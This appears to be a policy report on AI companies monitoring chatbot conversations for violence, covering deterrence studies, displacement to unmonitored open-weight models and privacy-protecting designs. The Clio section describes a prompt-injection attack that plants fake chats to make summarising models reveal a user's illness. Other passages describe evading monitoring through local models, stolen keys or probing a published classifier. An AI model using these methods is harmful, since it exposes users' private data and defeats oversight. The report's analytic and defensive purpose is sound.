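The best experiments on online deterrence come from Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania. For *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues set up a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. When 528 men aged 18 to 32 tried to reach it, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group went straight to the landing page, another saw a text warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal, and the third saw the same warning with an animation.

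Of the men who saw no warning, 60 percent tried to enter the site, compared with 43 percent of those who saw the text warning and 38 percent of those who saw the animated one. The text warning therefore cut attempts by more than a quarter, a difference that CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programs, describes as statistically significant. This is a large effect for a message that takes a few seconds to read, although about two in five men who saw a warning still tried to enter.

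The trial measured what the men did on one website. Some of those who turned back may have soon found similar material elsewhere, where the researchers could not track them. Researchers also can't offer people real child abuse images, so they have to use a substitute. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, tested 419 people with a site that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, and *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) used the same kind of site with 474 young men. Men looking for that material may be easier to deter than men looking for something they know is a crime.

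A British project tested warnings on people who searched for sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, two charities that work against child sexual abuse, developed a chatbot called reThink for Pornhub's UK site. When someone made such a search, a warning appeared, and the chatbot offered to connect them with a confidential helpline. According to IWF's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*, the site displayed the chatbot 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023, and searches for these images declined.

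Most sessions included only one such search, which is consistent with the warning having stopped people. But some people may have typed the term by accident, and others may have gone to another site. The main result is a downward trend over 18 months without a randomized comparison group, so other changes could have contributed. *reThink Chatbot*, a presentation of the results, adds that the effect diminished over time. Only 1,656 users asked for details of the charity's services, about one for every 1,700 times the chatbot appeared, and the helpline identified 68 callers who had used the chatbot.

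WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* reports 4,400,960 warnings, including those that appeared without the chatbot. The headline overstates the result, because one person can trigger many warnings and someone who stops searching on Pornhub may still search elsewhere. The project is good evidence that a visible warning changes what people do on the site that displays it, but much weaker evidence about what they do elsewhere, which is also the main uncertainty about monitoring AI chatbots.

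### How often does crime move?

Criminologists have studied for decades whether preventing crime in one place displaces it, as when cameras in one parking lot may send thieves to the next, and have found less displacement than most people expect. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder or riskier in a particular situation. They found displacement in 26 percent of the evaluations' 574 observations of whether crime had moved to another place, time, target or method.

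In 27 percent they found the opposite, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. If thieves don't know exactly where the cameras are, they may avoid the neighboring parking lots as well. Similarly, a person who reads that OpenAI reported someone to the FBI may stop asking any chatbot for help, including ones that nobody monitors.

The 26 percent is the share of observations in which two reviewers saw evidence "consistent with" displacement, not the share of crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends treating such figures only as a general guide. It also says that displacement, where it occurs, tends to be smaller than the gains from the project. A later review of 43 studies in larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, also found that displacement was not common.

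These results from physical crime are encouraging, but they probably understate how easily misuse of AI could move. A thief who moves to another neighborhood has to learn which cars are worth breaking into and how to get away, while a chatbot user may only have to open another website.

Studies of online communities also found partial displacement. In a 2021 study, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit took action against them. One was for Donald Trump's supporters and the other for "incels," men who resent their lack of sexual partners. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but the Trump supporters who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalization. A community that shrinks may be no less dangerous if its most committed members are the ones who move.

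### When pornography sites had to check ages

US age-verification laws offer a closer comparison. Since 2023, 25 states have passed laws requiring pornography sites to verify that users are adults. Pornhub blocked users in nearly all of those states, while its two largest competitors ignored the laws. A user in Texas could therefore hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), switch to a site that ignored the law, or stop watching pornography.

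*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) followed the browsing of a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. It compared states before and after Pornhub blocked access there with states where the site was still available. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 pornography sites, about 50 were already on sites that ignored the law, and those continued as before. Another 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to the sites that ignored the law, and people stopped spending the other 10 on these sites.

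The restrictions affected only the 50 hours on sites that complied. Of those, 60 percent continued on the same sites through a workaround, 20 percent moved to other sites and 20 percent ended. The split stayed stable for the two months the study covered. Nearly all of the hours that moved went to the two big competitors, and Brown and colleagues found no sign that users moved to obscure sites outside the top 25. Adults under 25 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more.

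Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to study the same laws in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51 percent, but searches for its noncompliant rival had risen by 48.1 percent. Brown and colleagues, who could see total viewing, found that it fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who looked only at Pornhub would therefore have overestimated how much viewing fell. OpenAI could make the same mistake if it counted fewer dangerous conversations on ChatGPT and concluded that fewer people were dangerous.

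The comparison is limited because the panel contained only adults and didn't record private browsing. A blocked website also differs from a monitored one. Texans couldn't use Pornhub normally even if they were willing to take a risk, and they had little reason to fear punishment for getting around the block. A would-be attacker can still use ChatGPT, so he has less reason to leave, but he has far more to lose if he stays. One pornographic video can also replace another almost perfectly, which may not be true of AI models.

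### How good are the unmonitored models?

The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service or its partners. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index of general ability and checked how much earlier a closed model had first matched each open model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

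The gap seems to be wider for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models on tasks such as finding software flaws and breaking into simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, reports a similar gap for a newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* also gives an estimate for general ability.

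| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

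These figures may overstate the open models' capabilities. *How far behind are open models* estimates that open models trail closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private tests, but by 4 to 6 months on public ones, which developers can more easily prepare for. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also assessed GLM-5.2 and found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

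However, a lag in months is a poor measure of how much help a particular person loses by switching models. An extortionist who needs the newest hacking abilities loses a lot, but someone who wants a threatening letter, or advice on getting a rifle past a front desk, could have had most of that help from a two-year-old model. OpenAI says that malicious groups do not need the most advanced models to cause real harm. Open-weight models can also do serious damage in skilled hands, even though they trail the best closed ones at hacking. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

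An open-weight model may also be monitored. The largest are too big for an ordinary computer, so most people use them through a company that runs them on its own servers and could, in principle, read the conversations. To avoid that, a user needs suitable hardware or a rented server. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that runs on one server scores 10 points below the overall leader on a widely used index, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models running on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. Someone with a good gaming computer can therefore have privacy now by accepting a model about a year behind the frontier.

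The available usage figures don't show how many people move to unmonitored models to avoid surveillance. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, were open-weight. Those requests still pass through OpenRouter and a hosting company, so the ranking measures popularity rather than secrecy. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. Developers mostly choose models to build software with, and many probably picked an open one for its price.

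Once a model is running on a private computer, nobody can flag a conversation, ban the user or call the police. AISI makes this point about publishing the weights of dangerous models, and adds that publication can't be undone because people will already have copies.

### What have criminals done so far?

In June 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, published on Schneier on Security, that threat actors would be running their own models within a year and that companies would then no longer be able to observe them. The prediction has come partly true.

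The clearest case of displacement involves a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user also described a much larger operation that had hundreds of staff and used locally run Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

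The refusal didn't stop the campaign, which is evidence for displacement. But one user whose colleagues ran their own models still asked an American chatbot to improve the wording of the group's internal reports, which is how OpenAI learned about the operation. The campaign achieved little. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views and posts on X that mostly got no response.

Other misusers seem to be using several models or thinking about switching. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this as increasingly common. CyberScoop reports that a group of users whose accounts showed signs of links to Chinese intelligence asked ChatGPT how to do the same work with DeepSeek.

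But plenty of criminals have kept using monitored models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, about two months past the end of Schneier's year. They include a Russian espionage group that used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it, and extortionists linked to the hacking collective ShinyHunters. One of the extortionists used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so the account would have pointed to the victim rather than him. Using a stolen key is another way to avoid surveillance, and it doesn't require switching to a weaker model.

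Even some products that promise to avoid surveillance depend on the big companies' models. Xanthorox, a tool for criminals, is advertised as a private, self-hosted AI. Google found that it relied on commercial models, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* notes that Gemini was one of them. Customers who thought they had escaped monitoring were sending their requests to the companies they wanted to avoid.

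These threat reports show that some people with something to hide still use monitored models, but not how many have moved to unmonitored ones. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, which could only include people who used Claude. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes the same point in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, and suggests that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being seen. If half of all skilled hackers had moved to unmonitored models last year, the reports might look much as they do now.

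### Two invented cases

Suppose 100 people want to misuse a chatbot and each would cause 1 unit of harm with its help, for a total of 100 without monitoring. The company then begins reporting dangerous users to the police, and people learn about it. Some give up and some move to an open-weight model. The company catches half of those who stay before they do harm. Assume also that a model that gives 60 percent of the help leads to 60 percent of the harm.

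| | Weak substitute | Strong substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | 30 people, no harm | 10 people, no harm |
| Move | 40 people × 60% = 24 | 80 people × 95% = 76 |
| Stay, half caught | 30 people × 50% = 15 | 10 people × 50% = 5 |
| Total harm | 39 | 81 |

Both totals are lower than 100, so monitoring reduces harm in either case. But companies already monitor, and they have to decide how visible and aggressive to make it. If the company had caught half of the 100 people quietly, with nobody giving up or moving, the harm would have been 50. Compared with that, the publicity reduces harm by 11 units if the substitute is weak and increases it by 31 if the substitute is strong.

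The reason is easiest to see person by person. Under quiet monitoring, each of the 100 causes half a unit of harm on average. Someone who gives up therefore saves 0.5 units. Someone who moves adds 0.1 units if the open model gives 60 percent of the help, and 0.45 if it gives 95 percent. Let g be the number who give up, d the number who move, h the share of help the other model gives, and c the share of the remaining users whom the company catches. The publicity reduces harm if:

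g × (1 − c) > d × (h − (1 − c))

Driving people away does more harm when a company is good at detection, because it would have caught more of them had they stayed. If the company catches 90 percent of those who stay, quiet monitoring leaves 10 units of harm. With the weak substitute, publicizing the monitoring would leave 27 units, 24 from those who moved and 3 from those who stayed.

The table also leaves out what the company learns from each person it catches. A conversation may reveal an accomplice, another target or a new method, as the Chinese user's status reports did. When people move to unmonitored models, the company loses the chance to notice them and the police lose the chance to warn anyone. If the Brazilian farmer, who denies the accusation, had typed his messages into a model on his own computer, no reviewer would have read them.

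This loss can change which policy is better. The company catches 50 people with quiet monitoring. With publicized monitoring, it catches 15 if the substitute is weak and 5 if it is strong. If each catch also prevents 0.2 units of harm by somebody else, total harm is 40 units with quiet monitoring, 36 with publicity and a weak substitute, and 80 with publicity and a strong one. The advantage of publicity in the weak case therefore shrinks from 11 units to 4. If each catch prevents more than about 0.31 units of harm by somebody else, quiet monitoring is better even when the substitute is weak.

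But quiet monitoring may not be a realistic or decent alternative. It works only as long as users don't understand what they have agreed to, and they can find out when arrests make the news. The calculation is more useful as a warning that harm can fall on one service while rising overall.

### Lawful users who leave

A novelist who doesn't want a stranger to read her murder scenes can also move to an open-weight model. This may be better for her than dropping the scenes, as users who stay on monitored models sometimes do. AISI lists private hosting, which sends no data back to the developer, as one of the benefits of open models. A hospital or law firm may also have good reasons to want this privacy.

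To get this privacy, she has to accept a weaker model, pay for hardware or a server, and spend at least an evening setting it up. In Mozilla's survey, 27 percent of developers named computing costs as a difficulty with open models, and 23 percent named the complexity of running them. The obstacles are surely greater for people without technical skills. A woman who is afraid of her husband also can't easily install a large AI model on the family computer without him noticing.

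People who leave monitored models also lose services that only a company can offer, such as OpenAI's alerts to a parent or trusted contact. An open-weight model may also suggest a crisis line, but nobody will find out if the user ignores it. No good public figures show how many lawful users have moved for privacy, so the size of these losses is unknown.

Their choices also affect the people who stay. In the earlier invented example, 810 planners made up 7.5 percent of the cases left after human review. If 80 percent of the planners moved elsewhere and the harmless users stayed, 162 planners would remain, and their share would fall to 1.6 percent. The company would be reading nearly as many innocent people's conversations to find a fifth as many dangerous ones. If harmless users who write about violence left at the same rate as the planners, the share would stay at 7.5 percent, but the company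 would have driven away thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

### Why most people may stay where they are

The main reason to doubt that surveillance will move misuse to unmonitored models is that people are lazy. ChatGPT is already on their phones, it remembers their earlier conversations, and it works. When Pornhub became unavailable in their states, the people Brown and colleagues studied did not use DuckDuckGo, the privacy-focused search engine, any more than before. They did use VPNs, but a VPN takes a few minutes to install and lets people keep using the site they know.

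Criminals can be just as careless. Some workers at a Cambodian scam operation gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, she opened another ChatGPT account and, as far as anyone knows, did not move to an unmonitored model. People like these may never read a news story about referrals, and a company can go on catching them for years.

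This is a strong argument against the prediction that surveillance will drive all dangerous users off the big services. It is a weaker reason for long-term confidence, because switching is getting easier. As smaller models improve, a private one may become an ordinary app that anyone can install, as VPNs did. Companies can also push people away by making their services more intrusive or more likely to refuse requests.

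Whether people move to unmonitored models also depends on who they are. A state-backed hacking group has the skill and money to run its own models, but it loses the most from using ones that are several months behind. A lonely man planning a shooting would lose almost nothing by using an older model, but he is less likely to know how to run one and may not think of it. The people most able to switch therefore have the strongest reason to stay, at least until unmonitored models catch up at hacking. Many of those who could already make do with an older model will probably keep confiding in the chatbot they know.

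## Which designs would lower the costs?

If most people keep confiding in monitored chatbots, the companies can still do a lot to limit the harm of a mistaken flag. They choose how much of a conversation their staff see, how long they keep it, who decides whether to refer it and what they try before a referral. Most of these choices reduce one kind of mistake but risk another.

| Design | Who sees what | What it reduces | What it can make worse |
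|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar conversations | Staff see summaries of groups first | Missed networks of accounts, false flags on harmless topics | Cheap searches of everyone's chats |
| Staged access | Reviewers see a passage before a name | Exposure of people flagged by mistake | Delay, passages read out of context |
| Short retention | Nobody, after deletion | Leaks and later misuse of dismissed flags | Missed patterns over months |
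| Independent panel | Outsiders see the hardest cases | Biased or careless decisions | Delay, more strangers reading |
| Ending a chat | Nobody new | Needless police visits | Potential victims get no warning |
| Alerting a parent or trusted contact | One person learns the general reason | Needless police visits, unnoticed crises | Danger if that person is abusive |
| Confidential computing | The provider can't read the chats | Nearly all exposure to staff | Missed threats |

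### Looking at groups before individuals

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) lets staff look for patterns without opening individual conversations. Claude reads each conversation in a large sample and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted help with, leaving out private details. Another model turns each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and an algorithm groups answers with similar numbers. The system drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. A novelist's question about getting a rifle past a front desk might end up in a group called "help with plotting thrillers," and an analyst would see only the group.

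When Anthropic audited a Clio run on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final summaries. But Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of it. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and plants fake chats that resemble that person's. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49, so Clio keeps the group only if the real chat joins it. The fake chats also contain instructions that trick the models into naming the person's illness in the summary. In tests on invented patients, the attack recovered the illness in up to 65 percent of cases, and when it found an illness in a summary, it was almost always the right one.

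Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, had researchers at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from data it was about to publish. They failed, according to the company's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Anthropic considers an attack using planted chats impractical, because outsiders learn the sampling dates only afterwards and a random sample would miss most of the fakes. Annamalai and colleagues reply that people close to a study could know its design in advance. An ordinary user is probably at little risk from this attack today, but the protection will weaken if planting chats in bulk gets cheaper.

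This dispute matters less for flagged users, because Anthropic uses a different version of Clio for safety work. That version skips the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and staff can trace its results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says only a small number of authorized staff can see the results. Flagged users therefore have to rely on Anthropic's rules about who may look, much as they do in ordinary human review.

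The safety version caught things that checking conversations one at a time would have missed. It exposed a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although none of the conversations broke the rules on its own. It also revealed harmless topics that Anthropic's classifiers kept flagging, including résumés, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Fixing one such error keeps everyone who writes about that topic from being wrongly flagged for it. But Anthropic found these errors by comparing the classifiers with scores from a Claude model, so it would have missed any error that both made.

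Clio is much less useful for finding a lone attacker because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't pick out a single case of extreme misuse. Its labels can also be unfair to individuals. Anthropic warns that they sometimes "assume the worst" and emphasize the most worrying conversations in a group. A label is therefore poor evidence against any one member, though it can justify a closer look at the group.

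The system is also cheap. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so a billion would cost less than $500,000 at that price. A company can therefore afford to check its classifiers regularly, but it could just as easily search everyone's conversations for a government's newest worry.

### What reviewers see, and for how long

A company could show a reviewer only the flagged passage at first, without the user's name or account details. If the passage was plainly harmless, she would dismiss it. Otherwise she would open the surrounding conversation and then earlier ones, recording a reason each time. She would learn the user's name only if the case might justify a referral. In the earlier invented example, reviewers dismissed about 990,000 of a million flags a year and would not have needed a name for most of them. OpenAI doesn't say whether its reviewers see names.

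Text can identify its writer even when the name is hidden. In 2006, AOL published search records with numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. A passage can also look worse out of context, so a reviewer who has seen only the passage should be able to dismiss the case but not escalate it.

In 2021, Apple proposed using encryption to enforce a similar threshold. Before uploading photos, iPhones would have compared them with known child abuse images, and Apple could not have opened any matches until an account had about 30. Apple dropped the plan in 2022, after critics warned that governments could make Apple search for other material. Counting matches also works poorly for threats, because a novelist may write 30 murder scenes while a man planning a murder may mention it once.

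Deleting dismissed flags quickly would reduce what a thief or a court order could expose. The company in the example would hold about 2 million dismissed conversations at any time if it kept them for two years, as Anthropic's rules allow for flagged chats, but about 81,000 if it deleted them after 30 days. But if one of the 90 planners its reviewers wrongly dismissed were flagged again, early deletion would make it harder to connect the two flags.

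A short note could preserve the connection without the full text. OpenAI has a model write narrow summaries of earlier safety concerns. ChatGPT uses them to respond more carefully, and the company keeps them only for a limited time. However, a note is a model's interpretation. If the model mistakes a joke for a grudge and the company has deleted the conversation, nobody can correct the note.

### Who should decide on a referral?

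Some of the best evidence for specialist panels comes from American schools. In a trial published in 2012, Dewey Cornell and colleagues randomly assigned 40 schools to train threat assessment teams or to wait. The teams, which typically included an administrator, a counselor and a police officer, judged whether a student who had made a threat meant it. Compared with students who made threats at the waiting schools, those at schools with teams had about four times the odds of receiving counseling and about a third of the odds of a long suspension. Teams can therefore make responses gentler, but the trial was far too small to show whether they prevent attacks.

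Britain's Prevent program uses panels on a national scale. It takes reports about people who may be drawn into terrorism, and local panels of police, health workers and others can offer those people voluntary support. In the year to March 2023, Prevent received 6,817 referrals, and the panels took on 645 people. The filter can fail. The teenager who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024 had been referred to Prevent three times, and officials closed each case without sending it to a panel. A later review found that they had put too much weight on his lack of a clear ideology.

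An independent panel would be most useful when the company has a stake in the decision, as Anthropic did when a user threatened its chief executive. OpenAI already consults outside experts on difficult cases, but it chooses which cases they see. A panel that reviewed only proposed referrals could stop needless ones but would miss a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the company decided not to refer. The panel would therefore also need to see serious cases that the company planned to close.

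At OpenAI's current rate of roughly 800 violence-related referrals a year, a panel would consider about two proposed referrals a day, plus the cases the company wanted to close. If an attack might be hours away, the company could call the police first and have the panel review the decision within days. But several more strangers would read each conversation.

### Responses short of the police

Refusing a request does not expose the conversation to anyone new. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and would not reconstruct how an attacker got his weapons, even if the information is available elsewhere. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking." OpenAI therefore doesn't have to judge who is dangerous, but historians and reporters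 also lose the detail, and a determined attacker can look it up.

The evidence for warnings is better, though it comes from pornography sites, where a short message deterred a substantial share of visitors. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced similar interventions to interrupt harmful behavior and direct people to help. Warnings suit people who are drifting toward harm better than those who have already decided to cause it.

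ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after this happens several times. No public trial shows whether this calms people. A novelist cut off mid-scene loses some time, but a woman describing her husband's attacks may conclude that nobody wants to hear about them. ChatGPT could reduce that harm by explaining why it ended the chat, leaving the conversation readable and offering a domestic violence hotline.

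Alerting a parent brings in someone who knows the child and can lock up a gun. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for paused accounts. But if a boy writes a revenge fantasy about the father who beats him, the alert could go to the father.

In May, OpenAI began offering trusted contacts to adults. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small trained team then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The contact learns that suicide came up in a worrying way but receives no transcript. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in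 ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human review for this purpose only after the user has received the warning, but users flagged for violence have no such promise.

A trial of a similar idea is somewhat encouraging. Cheryl King and colleagues randomly assigned 448 suicidal teenagers to usual care, either alone or with support from adults they had chosen. After 11 to 14 years, 13 of those assigned to usual care alone had died, compared with 2 of those assigned the added support. The numbers are small, and the researchers had not designed the trial to measure deaths. The adults also received training and weekly calls for three months, whereas a ChatGPT contact gets a message and a link to advice.

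The greatest danger is that the contact is the abuser. A controlling husband may insist that his wife name him as her contact, and an alert would then tell him that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. She can remove him in her settings, but not safely if he checks her phone. OpenAI could ask her privately before each alert whether it is still safe to contact him, and reviewers could withhold the alert if the chat mentioned abuse by him. Neither of OpenAI's two descriptions of the feature covers this.

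Trusted contacts are also a limited substitute for a police report, because the feature covers only suicide. If it also covered threats to others, a sister might well talk a man out of shooting his former manager, but she couldn't protect the manager if she failed. In other cases, the contact might be the target.

### Chats the company cannot read

The most private design prevents the provider from reading chats. Ordinary encryption protects a message only until it reaches the company's servers, which decrypt it so that the model can answer. Confidential computing keeps the message inside a sealed part of the chip that the server's operator is not supposed to be able to inspect. Before sending anything, the user's device gets a signed record from the chip of the software it is running and checks that record against a published version. Apple has used a related design for some of its AI features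 since 2024, and Confer, a chatbot from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, uses confidential computing for whole conversations.

The protection isn't perfect. In October 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from such chips by connecting less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, which outside hackers rarely have but the data center's operator always has. Homomorphic encryption, another method, allows computation on data without decrypting it, but it is far slower.

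If a company's employees can't read a chat, they can't review a flag or call the police. A classifier could still run inside the sealed area and make ChatGPT refuse, end the chat or show a crisis line. That would spare harmless users from human readers, but it would give a potential victim no warning. The classifier could instead release a conversation to reviewers if the conversation met a high threshold. Sam Altman described a similar design in September 2025. He said OpenAI was working on ways to keep chats private even from its employees, but that automated monitoring could still flag threats to someone's life for human review.

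Users would then have to trust the release rule. If the company published the classifier, anyone could check it, but an attacker could also test messages against it until some went undetected. An independent auditor could instead examine it in private and publish a fingerprint of the approved version, so that users' devices would connect only to that version. The company would still struggle to measure how many threats the classifier missed, because it couldn't read the conversations that stayed sealed.

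Some businesses have had a simpler form of this privacy through zero data retention contracts. Anthropic excluded trusted organizations with such contracts from the safety version of Clio, though the contracts no longer fully cover its most capable models. The exemption makes some sense, because a business has signed a contract and can investigate its own employees. But it gives the most privacy to customers with bargaining power, and it can also protect a thief who uses a stolen access key.

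### Putting a mistake right

A person can't contest a decision they don't know about. In the example, notifying every user whose conversation a reviewer read and dismissed would mean about 990,000 notices a year, and many of those people might stop asking sensitive questions. A log of these reviews in the account settings would be less alarming and would still let people find out. A banned user needs to know which conversation led to the ban and which rule it broke. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to give specific reasons when they suspend an account and to say whether software made the decision, though it is unclear how far this applies to chatbots.

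An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision, and the user should be able to add evidence. If the police clear a user, the company should reconsider the ban without waiting for an appeal. Google didn't do this for Mark, the father whose medical photographs it had reported.

Telling users immediately that they have been referred could warn someone who really is dangerous. American wiretap law deals with a similar problem by generally requiring notice to the target within 90 days after surveillance ends, unless a judge agrees to a delay. AI companies could adopt the same deadline for referrals.

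Correcting a report is harder than reversing a ban, because copies spread. OpenAI's report on the Brazilian farmer went through the FBI and a federal ministry before it reached the state police. If a company learns that a report was wrong, it should send a withdrawal to the agency that received the report and ask that agency to forward the withdrawal. Similarly, under European privacy law, a company that corrects or erases personal data must generally tell everyone it gave the data to. Amazon retracted more than a million false reports to NCMEC, so withdrawals are possible on a large scale. A company may hesitate to admit a mistake if the admission could be used against it in court, so a law could prevent plaintiffs from using a prompt correction as evidence.

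### What would outsiders need to know?

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. Rijo reports that it will explain how OpenAI detects, investigates and responds to violence, with anonymized examples, policy changes and "relevant data." OpenAI has not committed to specific figures, so it could keep this promise without publishing much that would help outsiders judge the system.

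| Figure needed | What it would show | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and users flagged for violence | How many people the software singles out | Nothing |
| Conversations that people read, and the share dismissed | How much privacy each referral costs | Nothing |
| Referrals by country and type of threat | Whether the company is reporting different kinds of cases | More than 200 in the third quarter, with no breakdown |
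| Outcomes, including unknown ones | How often police found a real danger | Links to two news reports |
| Referrals withdrawn | How often the company admits a mistake | Nothing |
| Time from flag to review and referral | Whether urgent cases wait over a weekend | A one-hour goal for trusted contact alerts only |
| Attacks by users it had flagged but not referred | How often it misses a danger it has seen | No regular count |

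The annual totals of referrals that Geist wants would be a start, but they would not show how many referrals were correct. Suppose a company made 200 referrals. Police confirmed a danger in 60 and found none in 50, and the company never heard back about the other 90. The share of correct referrals could then be anywhere from 30 to 75 percent. If the company left out the unknown cases, it could report 55 percent and hide that uncertainty.

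OpenAI already publishes figures of this kind about government demands. According to its report for the second half of 2025, it received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in one. It also received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in 62, affecting 84 accounts. OpenAI could use the same format for its own referrals. For countries with only one or two referrals, it could publish a range so that nobody could work out who was referred.

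The reports would also need to define their terms and keep the definitions fixed. If one report counts flagged messages and the next counts flagged users, an apparent fall may not be real. Even a bare total in the first report would be somewhat useful, because readers could subtract the third quarter's 200 or so referrals and see whether the number was still rising.
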